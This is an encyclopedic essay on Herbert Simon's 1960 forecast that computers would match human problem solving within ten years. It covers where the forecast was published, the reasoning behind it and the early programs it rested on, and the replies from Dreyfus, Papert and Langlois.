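# Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that computers would duplicate the brain's problem solving within a decade

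## What Simon wrote in 1960, and where he wrote it

In 1960 the American social scientist Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001) predicted that computers would match the brain's problem-solving powers within about ten years. Simon was one of the founders of artificial intelligence, then a new field in which a few researchers were writing programs for tasks that seemed to require judgement or insight. He made several forecasts about the field between 1957 and the mid-1960s, and later writers have often mixed them up, giving one forecast the date, deadline or source of another.

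Simon came to computers from the study of organisations. He took a degree in political science at the University of Chicago in 1936 and a doctorate there in 1943. He later moved to the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh (now Carnegie Mellon University). He helped build its business school, the Graduate School of Industrial Administration, according to the encyclopedia entry *Simon, Herbert A*. His main subject was how people decide when they cannot compare every option. *Herbert Alexander Simon*, a biography and bibliography from the library of the Prague University of Economics and Business (VŠE), retells his best-known illustration. A person searching a haystack with many needles in it can look for the sharpest one or stop at the first one sharp enough to sew with. Simon thought people and firms generally settle for an option that is good enough. His work on decisions in organisations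 won him the Nobel prize in economics in 1978.

Like the haystack problem, the problems that Simon gave to computers were problems of search. He, Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic, and then the General Problem Solver. Both programs relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that reduce the number of possibilities a person or program must examine but don't guarantee a solution. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, by the economist Richard Langlois (2002), quotes the three men's definition of a heuristic as "any principle or device" that contributes to a "reduction in the average search to solution". By this definition, a heuristic can fail on a particular problem as long as it reduces search on average. In the mid-1960s, Klahr and Leavitt's *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer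 Programs* described heuristic programs as ones that make good but not infallible guesses.

Suppose a game offers 30 legal moves at every turn. A program that looks four turns ahead and checks everything must examine 30 × 30 × 30 × 30, or 810,000, sequences of moves. If it uses a rule of thumb to pick the three most promising moves at each turn, it examines only 81 sequences, but the winning sequence may be among the 809,919 it skips.

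### The essay and its page

Simon made the ten-year prediction in an essay called "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". He wrote that "duplicating the problem-solving and information-handling capabilities of the brain" was "not far off" and that "it would be surprising if it were not accomplished within the next decade". Langlois, whose whole paper rereads this essay, quotes the sentence and places it on page 32. He also quotes Simon's remark on the same page that "we are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs", so the ten-year prediction did not extend to the body's work.

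The essay appeared in Anshen and Bach's *Management and Corporations, 1985* (1960), a 253-page McGraw-Hill volume that came out of a symposium for the tenth anniversary of the business school Simon had helped to build. VŠE lists the essay at pages 17 to 55 and a discussion of it at pages 201 to 209. Langlois's reference list gives the same page range for the essay, though it gives the book's title incorrectly as "Management and the Corporations". All the passages he quotes from the essay, from page 22 to page 38, fall within that range. The library records and Langlois's citations are strong evidence for the volume and page numbers, but the exact wording depends on his transcription.

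The editors asked Simon about machines in the year of the book's title, a quarter of a century away. This is why another forecast in the same essay, which is easy to confuse with the ten-year prediction, refers to twenty-five years. On page 22 Simon predicted that "within the very near future", meaning "much less than twenty-five years", it would be technically possible to replace people with machines in every function in an organisation. He expected a tested theory of human thinking, including its interaction with emotions, attitudes and values, within the same period.

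The two forecasts differ in scope as well as date. The page 22 claim covers everything people do in organisations, including work with the eyes, hands and legs, while the ten-year forecast covers only problem solving and information handling, which Simon thought was the easier part. Combining them would wrongly suggest that he predicted machines capable of every kind of work by 1970.

VŠE lists two early reprints of the essay, one in M. Phillipson's anthology *Automation: Implications for the Future* (1962) and one in *Readings in Managerial Psychology* (1964), edited by H. J. Leavitt and L. Pondy. It also lists Simon's "Management by Machines: How Much and How Soon?", from *The Management Review* for November 1960, which looks from its title and date like a magazine version of the same argument. In 1965 Simon included the essay in a book of his own.

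Each reprint made the deadline a little easier to misread. Simon wrote "the next decade" in 1960, which put the deadline at 1970. A reader who saw the phrase in a book dated 1965, and did not look up where the chapter came from, would naturally take the deadline to be 1975.

### Why another book gets the credit

Most writers who cite a source for Simon's ten-year prediction name a different work, *The New Science of Management Decision*, which Harper published in 1960 as the third volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures. Google Books lists its length as 50 pages.

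The confusion arises partly because the author-and-date style cites both texts as "Simon 1960". The essay begins on page 17 of its volume and the lectures run to 50 pages, so "Simon 1960, p. 32" could refer to either one. Only the full entry in a reference list distinguishes them, and writers tend to leave it out when they borrow a quotation from one another. The essay is also less well known than the lectures. Langlois calls it "somewhat neglected" and one of Simon's more obscure works. A writer who half remembered a Simon quotation from 1960 would probably think of the lectures first.

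Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, probably caused more confusion about the source, because it combined the essay and the lectures, which had been published separately in 1960. The New York Public Library's catalogue lists a preface, an introduction on computers and automation, and three parts: a study of the long-range economic effects of automation, the corporation essay (under the slightly altered title "Will the corporation be managed by machines?"), and the lectures, "The new science of management decision".

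Cataloguers then treated the books as editions of one work whose title had changed. A note in the New York record gives *The New Science of Management Decision* as the title of the 1960 edition and the revised 1977 edition. The University of Southern Indiana's library has the same note in its record for Simon's 1965 book. The note is reasonable for the lectures but misleading for the essay. A reader who finds the ten-year sentence in the 1965 book and looks for its first appearance will follow the note to the 1960 edition, which was the slim volume of lectures. No record shows that anyone made exactly this mistake, but it is an easy one to make.

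The 1977 edition of *The New Science of Management Decision* may have strengthened the book's link to the prediction. *Bibliography of Herbert A. Simon* (2016) lists it as a revised edition from Prentice-Hall. If Simon kept the essay in it, as the library note suggests, that edition contains the ten-year sentence, and writers who cite it have a correct source but not the original one. The bibliography gives no table of contents, so the essay's presence remains unconfirmed. The title of the 1979 Italian translation, roughly "computing, business management and the organisation of work", is weak evidence that the essay was included, because it would suit a broader book than the original lectures.

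The sentence appears on page 32 of the essay. It is usually credited to the lectures, but without a comparable page reference. Simon could also have used it there in 1960, as one of the lectures' headings is "Heuristic problem solving", which would suit a forecast about duplicating the brain's problem solving. Google Books offers no readable text of the lectures, so whether they contain the sentence is unconfirmed.

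### The forecasts that writers confuse

Simon's dated predictions from these years fall into four groups.

| Forecast | Source | Deadline | What Simon claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1957 forecasts (with Newell) | Talk of 1957, printed in *Operations Research*, January–February 1958 | 1967 | A digital computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it; will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem"; and will write music that critics accept as having "considerable aesthetic value". Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs or as "qualitative statements" |
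| The ten-year sentence | "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960), p. 32 | 1970 | Duplicating the brain's problem-solving and information-handling capabilities is "not far off", and it would be surprising if it took more than a decade |
| The claim about organisations | The same essay, p. 22 | Well before 1985 | It will be technically possible to substitute machines for "any and all human functions in organizations" |
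| The twenty-year sentence | Disputed: *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) or *The Shape of Automation* (1965) | 1980 or 1985 | Machines will be capable of "doing any work that a man can do" |

The 1957 forecasts are the best documented. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where the chess prediction had appeared. Simon replied that he and Newell had made it at a 1957 meeting of the Operations Research Society of America and published it the next year in "Heuristic Problem Solving: The Next Advance in Operations Research" (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998). He advised Rapaport to read the entire article to see why they had made the four predictions, and said he would make them again in an equivalent position. Rapaport's reading list for his University at Buffalo course, *Philosophy of Computer Science*, places the chess forecast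 on page 7 of the article. Both men are listed as authors, but Simon gave the talk, which may be why the predictions are so often attributed to him alone.

The talk is also the closest precursor of the ten-year sentence. The economics blog Conversable Economist reprints long extracts from it, including the passage directly after the four numbered predictions. In that passage, Simon said that there were already machines that could think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it was "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He said this would happen "in a visible future" but gave no number of years. The ten-year limit in 1957 applied to four particular achievements that an outsider could in principle check: a chess title, a theorem, a piece of music, and the state of a science.

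Simon's 1960 forecast that computers would duplicate the brain's problem-solving capabilities within a decade was much closer to the general claim than his ten-year forecasts of 1957. This made it bolder but also vaguer, since no title, such as world chess champion, would show that it had come true. The wording was a little softer in one respect. In 1957 Simon had said flatly that certain things would happen within ten years, whereas in 1960 he said he would be surprised if the forecast did not come true.

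The twenty-year sentence is the hardest of the four to trace to a source. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965 without naming a book. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, an anonymous web page that tracks failed predictions, attributes it to *The Shape of Automation* and so puts the deadline at 1985. *This week in The History of AI*, a history blog on AIWS.net, attributes it to *The New Science of Management Decision*. None gives a page number, and the wording varies slightly between them ("any work that a man can do", "any work a man can do"), as often happens when people copy a quotation from one another.

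Both credits could be correct. If the sentence was in the 1960 lectures, Simon would have reprinted it with them in 1965, and the twenty years ended in 1980. But Simon may have first written the sentence in 1965, perhaps in the introduction, and someone relying on the library note that equates the two books could then have credited it to the 1960 book as well. In that case the deadline would be 1985.

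A third candidate is the corporation essay itself, since it too went into the 1965 book and its page 22 claim has nearly the same content. Langlois quotes that claim with its limit of "much less than twenty-five years" and does not quote a twenty-year version, but he was choosing passages for his own purposes, so the omission is weak evidence. At present there is no evidence that the twenty-year sentence came from the essay, and where it first appeared is still unknown. The sentence's phrase "any work" includes the manual and physical jobs that Simon, on page 32 of the essay, had put much further off than the work of the brain.

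## What the prediction claimed, and the argument behind it

How much Simon claimed in his ten-year prediction depends mainly on what "duplicating" means. It could mean that a machine gets results as good as a person's, even if its method is different, as a pocket calculator's is for long division. Or it could mean that the machine goes through the same steps as a person, trying the same ideas and getting stuck in the same places.

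The second reading would be far-fetched from most forecasters, but Simon spent much of this period working on it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* includes a letter in which he objects to their calling the idea a metaphor. He regarded programs that simulate thought as psychological theories, with the same standing as the equations of physics. In 1958 the mathematician Richard Bellman called it "irresponsible" to write of machines that think, learn and create without defining the terms. Simon and Newell replied that the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

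They also compared the steps of the General Problem Solver (GPS) with transcripts of people thinking aloud as they solved problems. In a 1961 talk printed that year in *Computers and Automation*, they reported that the person and the program often followed the same path, including blind alleys, for up to several minutes. In some comparisons, a person worked through the program by hand. This is evidence for the second reading, but only for short stretches of a few kinds of problem.

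Neither reading requires a machine built like a brain. Newell, Shaw and Simon said explicitly in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958) that they were not comparing computer parts with brain parts. The equal-results reading fits Simon's sentence better, because he said machines would duplicate "capabilities", and a capability is something one can do. His claim about how people think appears separately, in the essay's forecast on page 22 of a tested theory of human thought. But much of his evidence concerned matching steps, so a reader in 1960 could reasonably have taken him to mean both.

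### The brain before the body

The phrase "problem-solving and information-handling" leaves out seeing, grasping and walking. On page 31, in a passage that Langlois quotes, Simon listed three things people still did better than machines: using the brain as a flexible problem solver, using the senses and hands flexibly, and using the legs to carry the rest where it was needed. He expected machines to match people in the first well before the other two.

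Early robots supported Simon's order, though many people would have guessed the opposite, since small children can pick up blocks and few adults can prove theorems. According to an essay in the archive of Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival of art and technology, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. The reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

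Simon saw a way round the difficulty. On page 33 he wrote that one can either build a machine flexible enough for its surroundings or simplify the surroundings to suit the machine. Langlois gives the example of rough country, which explorers crossed on foot but a locomotive can cross only after someone has laid track. A factory could therefore automate a good deal of physical work without a machine that matched the human hand.

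Simon expressed high confidence with "It would be surprising if it were not", but he gave no number. The phrase fits odds of four to one or fifty to one, and a failure would count much more heavily against a prediction made at fifty to one. The prediction was also about capability, which is different from use. Simon wrote that being able to build thinking machines "says nothing of how we shall use them", and his views on employment depend on this distinction.

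### The argument in three premises

Simon gave a short version of his reasoning on page 22. Computers were becoming able to replace people in thinking and deciding tasks, he wrote, "because we can now write complex information-processing programs for computers". His papers with Newell and Shaw fill in the rest. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Thinking is the manipulation of symbols, guided by heuristics.
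2. Existing programs already do this on some problems.
3. The remaining problems need more of the same.

A symbol here is any pattern that stands for something. In a 1994 interview with *Omni* magazine, Simon rejected the suggestion that computers only crunch numbers. He said that the electromagnetic fields in a computer and the neurons in a skull can both represent words, numbers or pictures. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the strong form of this view, the physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a physical system that processes symbols has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligence.

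If symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence, a computer can in principle be intelligent. The separate claim that it is necessary implies that people must also think by processing symbols. Simon's ten-year prediction, read as a claim about results, requires only that symbol processing be sufficient.

### How the Logic Theorist and GPS worked

The second premise had the best support. The Logic Theorist worked on problems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. Newell and colleagues rated the book's early problems about as hard as high-school geometry.

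For example, the first theorem in the book's second chapter is "(p implies not-p) implies not-p", which means that a sentence that implies its own falsehood is false. The proof starts from the axiom "(p or p) implies p". Replacing p with not-p gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". *Principia* defines "a implies b" as "not-a or b", so the program may rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

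The difficulty is finding the right axiom and the right substitution among many useless ones. The Logic Theorist searched for known expressions that resembled the target. To prove B, it could also work backwards by looking for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then trying to prove A.

Newell and colleagues gave the Logic Theorist the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in order, and it proved 38. About half of the proofs took less than a minute each, and a few took between 15 and 45 minutes. The program stored each theorem it proved and relied heavily on these theorems in later proofs. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds when it had the earlier theorems, but failed when it had only the axioms. When the researchers added one earlier theorem as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. They pointed out that hints help people in the same way.

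GPS separated the method of solving problems from the facts about any particular problem. Simon explained it to *Omni* with the example of getting to the airport:

1. GPS compares the present situation with the goal and finds a difference, which is that the traveller is 20 miles from the airport.
2. It searches its memory for tools that reduce distance, such as a bicycle, a helicopter or a taxi, and selects the taxi.
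3. It checks the conditions for using a taxi. One is that a taxi must be there, and none is.
4. Getting a taxi becomes a new, smaller goal. GPS searches for a tool that removes this difference and finds the telephone.
5. The traveller phones and the taxi comes. GPS returns to the original goal, applies the taxi, and the distance is gone.

The airport was an illustration for magazine readers, but GPS did solve the Missionaries and Cannibals puzzle, which a man at the broadcaster CBS had suggested. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Simon and Newell reported in *Computers and Automation* that the puzzle required some reorganisation of the program but no new kinds of goal or method. They were also adding a planning method, which would solve a simplified version of a problem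 first. For example, a plan for proving that cos²x + sin²x equals tan x cot x might be to get rid of the cosines and sines and then bring in tangents and cotangents.

Both programs therefore did what premise 2 says. They solved problems that people find mildly difficult, and they did it by selective search.

### Wang's program

Newell and colleagues acknowledged the standard warning that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", but they thought the lack of any workable alternative strengthened their case that thinking needs selective search. The main alternative they had devised was an exhaustive search, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years on theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

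In the summer of 1958, at IBM's laboratory in Poughkeepsie, New York, the logician Hao Wang wrote a better alternative to the Logic Theorist. He reported in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960) that his program proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes, or less than half a minute excluding input and output. It proved Theorem 2.45 in about three seconds, compared with the Logic Theorist's 12 minutes, and took about six seconds to prove Theorem 2.31, which the Logic Theorist had given up on after 23 minutes.

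It used no heuristics. Wang wrote each problem with an arrow, meaning that if everything on the left is true, something on the right is true. His rules remove one logical connective ("not", "or" and so on) at a time, until only letters remain. Theorem 2.45 says that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false:

- not-(P or Q) → not-P
- → not-P, (P or Q)
- P → (P or Q)
- P → P, Q

In each of the first two steps, an expression moves across the arrow and loses its "not". The third step splits the "or". P is now on both sides of the arrow, so the theorem holds. Every step makes the problem simpler, so the procedure always finishes, with either a proof or a counterexample. Wang ran it on a different computer, an IBM 704, which may explain some of the difference in speed, but not the theorems that the Logic Theorist failed to prove or the thousands of years.

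Wang wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon had "failed even to kill the chicken with their butcher's knife". He also thought it hardly fair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with a particularly inefficient algorithm.

Wang's result weakens only part of premise 1. His program also manipulates symbols, so it is not evidence against the idea that symbol manipulation can produce intelligent results. But it shows that some problems people solve by selective search have a quicker mechanical solution, so a machine's success on them is weak evidence about how people think. Wang accepted that partial strategies might be useful where no efficient general algorithm exists, and gave number theory as an example. Most everyday problems, including getting to the airport, also lack such an algorithm.

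Simon answered comparisons of this sort by saying that he wanted to model human thought. He told *Omni* that his and Newell's early chess program, which played badly, was meant to explore "how people played it" and not how a computer could play. A contributor to a mailing-list discussion, *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?* (2011), defends the Logic Theorist in the same way, saying that Wang wanted an efficient way to find proofs while Newell and Simon were asking a psychological question.

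The defence is reasonable for GPS but less so for the Logic Theorist. Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that they had built the Logic Theorist "in order to get a program that would prove theorems in logic" and had not fitted it to human data. They had believed a practical program would need many human methods, but Wang proved them wrong for these theorems.

Wang's success supported Simon's ten-year prediction in one sense. If duplicating the brain's problem solving means matching its results, then methods that no person would use also count, and Wang had just shown that such methods could be very good.

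### The step from some problems to all

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is an extrapolation. The programs of 1960 could establish that machines solved some problems by symbol manipulation, but not that the remaining problems were of the same kind or that ten years would be enough to solve them. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later attacked this premise and the first.

Simon had existing programs to extrapolate from. By 1961 he and Newell could point to a dozen or more that played chess and checkers, proved theorems, composed music, designed electric motors or learned to form concepts, a wide range for a field about five years old. But they admitted that their tests of the General Problem Solver covered only "a fairly limited range of formal problem-solving situations".

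They considered how a child learns to speak to explore how much further GPS might go. The child hears an adult say "dog", tries to say it, notices a difference between the two sounds, and adjusts. In GPS's terms, the sounds are the objects and changes in mouth movements are the tools. The child can also correct one part of a word at a time, which narrows the search from tens of thousands of possible words to a few hundred speech sounds, then to perhaps half a dozen tongue positions.

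The account is ingenious, but GPS had not learned to speak. Simon and Newell had described the child's learning in the program's terms, and they said it was far from certain how GPS would learn which adjustment corrects which difference. In Missionaries and Cannibals, people had supplied this kind of knowledge. If finding the right description of a problem is much of the work of solving it, premise 3 assumes that the unfinished part of that work resembles the finished part.

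The Logic Theorist's results gave another reason for caution. Its running time rose sharply with each extra step in a proof, "perhaps exponentially", according to Newell and colleagues. It proved theorem 2.12 in ten seconds when one step was enough, but took fifteen minutes, 90 times as long, when the proof needed three. At that rate, a five-step proof would take more than 22 hours and a seven-step proof about 84 days. One theorem is too little evidence to establish the rate, but growth of this kind would quickly use up any gain from faster computers. The program needed better heuristics, and nobody could say how long these would take to find.

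The ten-year limit also depended on how many people would work on the problems. Simon told *Omni* that when he made his chess forecast, he had expected "a huge increase in effort on computer chess" that never came. He probably expected a similar increase when he made the 1960 prediction, which covered far more than chess.

### Why people would keep their jobs

Simon did not expect the machines he predicted to put everyone out of work. His reason was comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. On page 25 he imagined computers a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. In that case, he expected the proportion of bookkeepers in the workforce to fall and that of stenographers to rise.

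For example, a firm with one spare hour of computer time might use it to replace either 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of stenography. Using it for bookkeeping saves 900 more hours of human work, so the firm gains more by doing that and still paying stenographers, even though the computer is better at both jobs.

Simon applied the same reasoning to management. If computers matched executives in quality, but made investment decisions a hundred times faster and handled employees' grievances only ten times faster, computers would choose the investments and executives would handle the grievances. Full employment in 1970 would therefore not have been evidence that the prediction had failed.

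The argument depends on computer time being scarce, and it doesn't determine how much people would earn. If an hour of computer time costs $500, and the computer can do an hour of a person's bookkeeping for 50 cents and an hour of a person's dictation for $5, a firm has no reason to pay a stenographer more than $5 an hour. If the price of computer time falls to $50, that limit falls to 50 cents. People would still have a comparative advantage in dictation, but they might not be able to live on the pay.

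Simon expected people to move into work that was hard to make routine. Langlois lists the jobs Simon had in mind: small tasks not worth automating, maintenance, management, design, and personal services, where the customer is the unpredictable part. Simon wrote on page 38, "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen".

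## How Dreyfus and later critics used Simon's forecasts

Simon's most persistent critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT. In 1964 Dreyfus gave a talk on artificial intelligence at the RAND Corporation, the research institute where Simon had seen Newell and Shaw work on a computer in the early 1950s. RAND published a 90-page version the next year as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). It begins with Simon's 1957 talk and quotes the four forecasts in full, along with the undated prediction that machines would one day handle every problem the human mind had tackled. Dreyfus hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967, when the ten years ran out, "to measure their vision against reality".

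Dreyfus did not quote the ten-year sentence of 1960 anywhere in the paper. The bibliography lists ten works that Simon wrote or co-wrote, but neither the corporation essay nor *The New Science of Management Decision*. The closest thing in the paper is a 1958 remark by Newell, Shaw and Simon that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the problem-solving power they still needed. That remark is the third premise of the argument behind the ten-year sentence, so Dreyfus attacked Simon's reasoning without mentioning this conclusion.

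Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Its first part is titled "Ten Years of Research in Artificial Intelligence (1957–1967)", the same ten years the 1957 forecasts covered. The deadline for Simon's 1960 prediction had also passed by 1972, so quoting it would have suited Dreyfus's purpose well. It is unconfirmed whether he did so in the book or its later editions.

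### Early success, then difficulty

Dreyfus looked at research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In the first three he found early success on easy cases followed by unexpected difficulties, while pattern recognition had been hard from the start.

Machine translation had cost the most. Anthony Oettinger built a mechanical dictionary in 1954 that translated text word by word, and five government agencies spent about $16 million on the problem over the next ten years. By 1963 Oettinger thought the outlook was "grim" for anyone still hoping for good automatic translation. In geometry, Herbert Gelernter's program proved some school theorems in 1959. Gelernter wrote soon afterwards that few experts would deny that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but machines did not do so in that time.

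Dreyfus also collected examples of exaggerated praise. The cybernetics researcher W. Ross Ashby had admired Gelernter's program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. The program had proved an elementary theorem about triangles with two equal sides, and historians credit the same proof to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

Dreyfus's best-known example is a chess game. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced in 1958 that they had written a chess program. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Dreyfus accused the three men of keeping quiet about such defeats while other people exaggerated what chess programs could do. Simon told *Omni* in 1994 that the child was "a pretty bright one".

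One loss by a program that its authors had described as not yet fully debugged is weak evidence about the future of computer chess. Dreyfus's finding that the program had not improved in the five years since was better evidence, as was the testimony of researchers such as Oettinger, who had every reason to want the work to succeed.

### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

Dreyfus explained the difficulties by three things that people do and that, he believed, no digital program could do.

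Dreyfus argued that programs, which could only count out possibilities one by one, lacked human abilities such as what he called fringe consciousness. Newell and Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud. The player first noticed that an opposing rook was undefended and only then worked through possible moves. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a player considers far fewer than 100 positions before moving, so Dreyfus thought this one could not have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. He concluded that the player must have taken in the whole board without attending to each part of it, much as people hear a ticking clock without noticing it until it stops.

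Dreyfus also discussed the ability to tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones. The planning method for the General Problem Solver (GPS) depended on knowing which features to ignore, and Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had made that choice themselves. Before the program ran, they sorted its twelve rules of logic into eight that made important changes and four that did not. He argued that a program able to do this sorting would need another program to specify what counted as important, and so on without end.

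The last was tolerance of ambiguity. Dreyfus borrowed an example from the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds that "the box was in the pen". Readers know how big toy boxes are, so they take the pen to be a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out. Dreyfus added that people remove only as much ambiguity as they need to. "Stand near me" can mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. He thought a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle any one of them, because each depends on the others.

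From these three abilities Dreyfus derived a division of intelligent activity into four areas.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables; word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| Everyday, informal activity | Understanding language; riddles; recognising varied or distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |
| Simple formal systems | Elementary logic; noughts and crosses; checkers | Programmable, with the field's only unqualified successes |
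| Complex formal systems | Chess; go; harder mathematics | Programmable "to only a small extent" |

Dreyfus placed Hao Wang's logic program, which had outperformed the Logic Theorist without heuristics, among the simple formal systems, and cited it as proof that heuristics were a handicap there. He used the table to challenge Simon's extrapolation. If everyday activity differs in kind from elementary logic, success in logic is no evidence that computers will master everyday activity, within ten years or later.

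### Too early, or impossible?

Dreyfus made two claims that need different evidence. The first was that Simon's dates were far too early. This already looked likely in 1965, because chess programs were still weak and Simon's forecast left only two years for a computer to win the world title.

Dreyfus's second claim was that digital computers would never reach the goal. He recognised that slow progress alone could not prove this. He asked whether the field was like an object nearing the speed of light, where each gain is harder than the last, or like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. A few years of disappointing programs would look much the same either way. His argument for impossibility therefore rested on the three human abilities.

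Dreyfus conceded that the brain obeys the laws of physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He objected on practical grounds, because nobody knew the equations and even the simplest reaction would take prohibitively long to calculate. In the 1972 book, he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body if they used components sufficiently like human ones, but he ruled out doing so with a digital computer.

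Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later contrasted researchers who, like Simon, treated the mind as a manipulator of symbols with others who simulated the interactions of neurons and took learning, not problem solving, as their model of intelligence. Today's language models come from the second tradition. They run on digital computers, and they translate and answer questions in everyday language, an area Dreyfus had called "totally intractable" for such machines. His doubts about Simon's method have therefore held up much better than his doubts about the goal. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) was still confident about both doubts, and he described the book as a view of "a bygone period of history" because he thought the dream of artificial intelligence was ending.

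### The replies

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus kept mixing three claims: that computers have a limit somewhere, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do.

Papert thought the claim about a limit was useless unless someone said where the limit was. He also objected that Dreyfus, in claiming that the field had stagnated, never explained how to measure progress and relied almost entirely on early papers. He compared the field with aviation. The pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers of the 1960s worked on specialised problems and could not have built an aeroplane alone. An outsider who expects every researcher to produce a thinking machine will mistake this specialisation for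 stagnation.

Papert's best point was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital machines from the small ones of the first decade, and never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no room for numbers between "twenty" and "enormous". Much of the later progress in AI came from increases in capacity on this scale.

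Papert defended Simon's honesty rather than his dates, and said explicitly that he was debating only Dreyfus's arguments and not his conclusions. He called the charge of hiding failures unfounded, and said that Dreyfus had taken difficulties Newell and Simon reported openly and declared them permanent. This is partly true, since Dreyfus's evidence about GPS included a 1962 report in which Newell listed its unsolved problems. But Papert also wrote that it would be easier to accuse Simon of underestimating the field in public. This was an odd claim in January 1968, two months after the deadline for the 1957 forecasts had passed with no computer close to winning the world chess title.

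Papert also enjoyed reporting that MacHack, a chess program Greenblatt had written at MIT, had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press. Dreyfus had said in 1965 that no program could play "even amateur chess", and MacHack soon made that remark out of date. The game had no bearing on his claims about language or everyday judgement. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books was tired of both stories and found the child's victory in 1960 even less interesting than MacHack's over Dreyfus.

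Simon was still answering Dreyfus in 1994. When an interviewer from *Omni* suggested that AI had a disappointing record, Simon called this "a myth that Mr. Dreyfus began promulgating back in the Seventies". He said the amount of published research showed steady progress over 35 years. He compared AI with physics, in which a few great years early in the twentieth century, such as 1905 and 1925, were separated by periods when physicists were mostly confused.

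Simon's comparison with physics is a good answer to anyone who takes a slow decade as proof of failure. The rest of his reply is weaker, because a count of papers measures how much work people did, not how close they came to the goal. Bar-Hillel also expressed disappointment before Dreyfus did. In 1960, five years before *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he described the early optimism about translation as an illusion, and Dreyfus quoted him.

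### Langlois and the economic question

Dreyfus and Simon disagreed about what computers could do. Langlois, who does quote the ten-year sentence, thought this was the wrong thing to argue about. He remarked that people don't remember the 1970s for computers that duplicated human thought, but he gave no simple answer to whether Simon was wrong. He held that the words "prediction" and "duplication" obscure two points: brains and computers are machines with different designs, and economic considerations determine which machines people build.

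He argued that it is usually better to build a machine that does a narrow range of things very well. The owner of a small computer shop can assemble almost any machine a customer describes, and can also hold a conversation and cook supper. Dell's automated system offers only the choices on its menu, but it produces far more computers at a much lower cost, and giving it unrelated skills such as cooking would bring no benefit. He attributed human flexibility to evolution, which fitted people to a changeable world where they had to solve many kinds of problem.

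Langlois's economic argument usefully explains why firms in 2002 bought narrow software and kept flexible employees, but it doesn't settle whether Simon's ten-year prediction was right. Simon predicted what computers would be able to do, not whether firms would use them, so his prediction could be true even if nobody bought such a machine. Langlois's argument also assumes that flexibility is expensive to build, and it is much weaker once a company can train one general model and sell it for thousands of different tasks.

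### Simon in arguments about today's forecasts

Langlois is unusual in choosing the ten-year forecast. Other writers who want an example of early overconfidence generally use the twenty-year forecast that machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is shorter and broader, so its failure is easier to see. Brey (2001), in an essay on Dreyfus's philosophy, uses this forecast, dated 1965 and due in 1985, to illustrate the period's optimism, although Dreyfus had begun his own attack with the forecasts of 1957. The website AGIRecord lists the same forecast as "closed" and incorrect because no general-purpose machine could do arbitrary human work in 1985.

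That is a fair judgement of Simon's date, but critics have often gone further and treated the missed date as a sign that the goal was foolish. In the early 1980s, a critic in The New York Review of Books attacked Japan's ambitious new computer project by citing the passage from the 1957 talk about machines matching the whole range of the human mind. The critic called the ambition as "absurd" as it had been 25 years earlier, although Simon had set no deadline for it in that passage.

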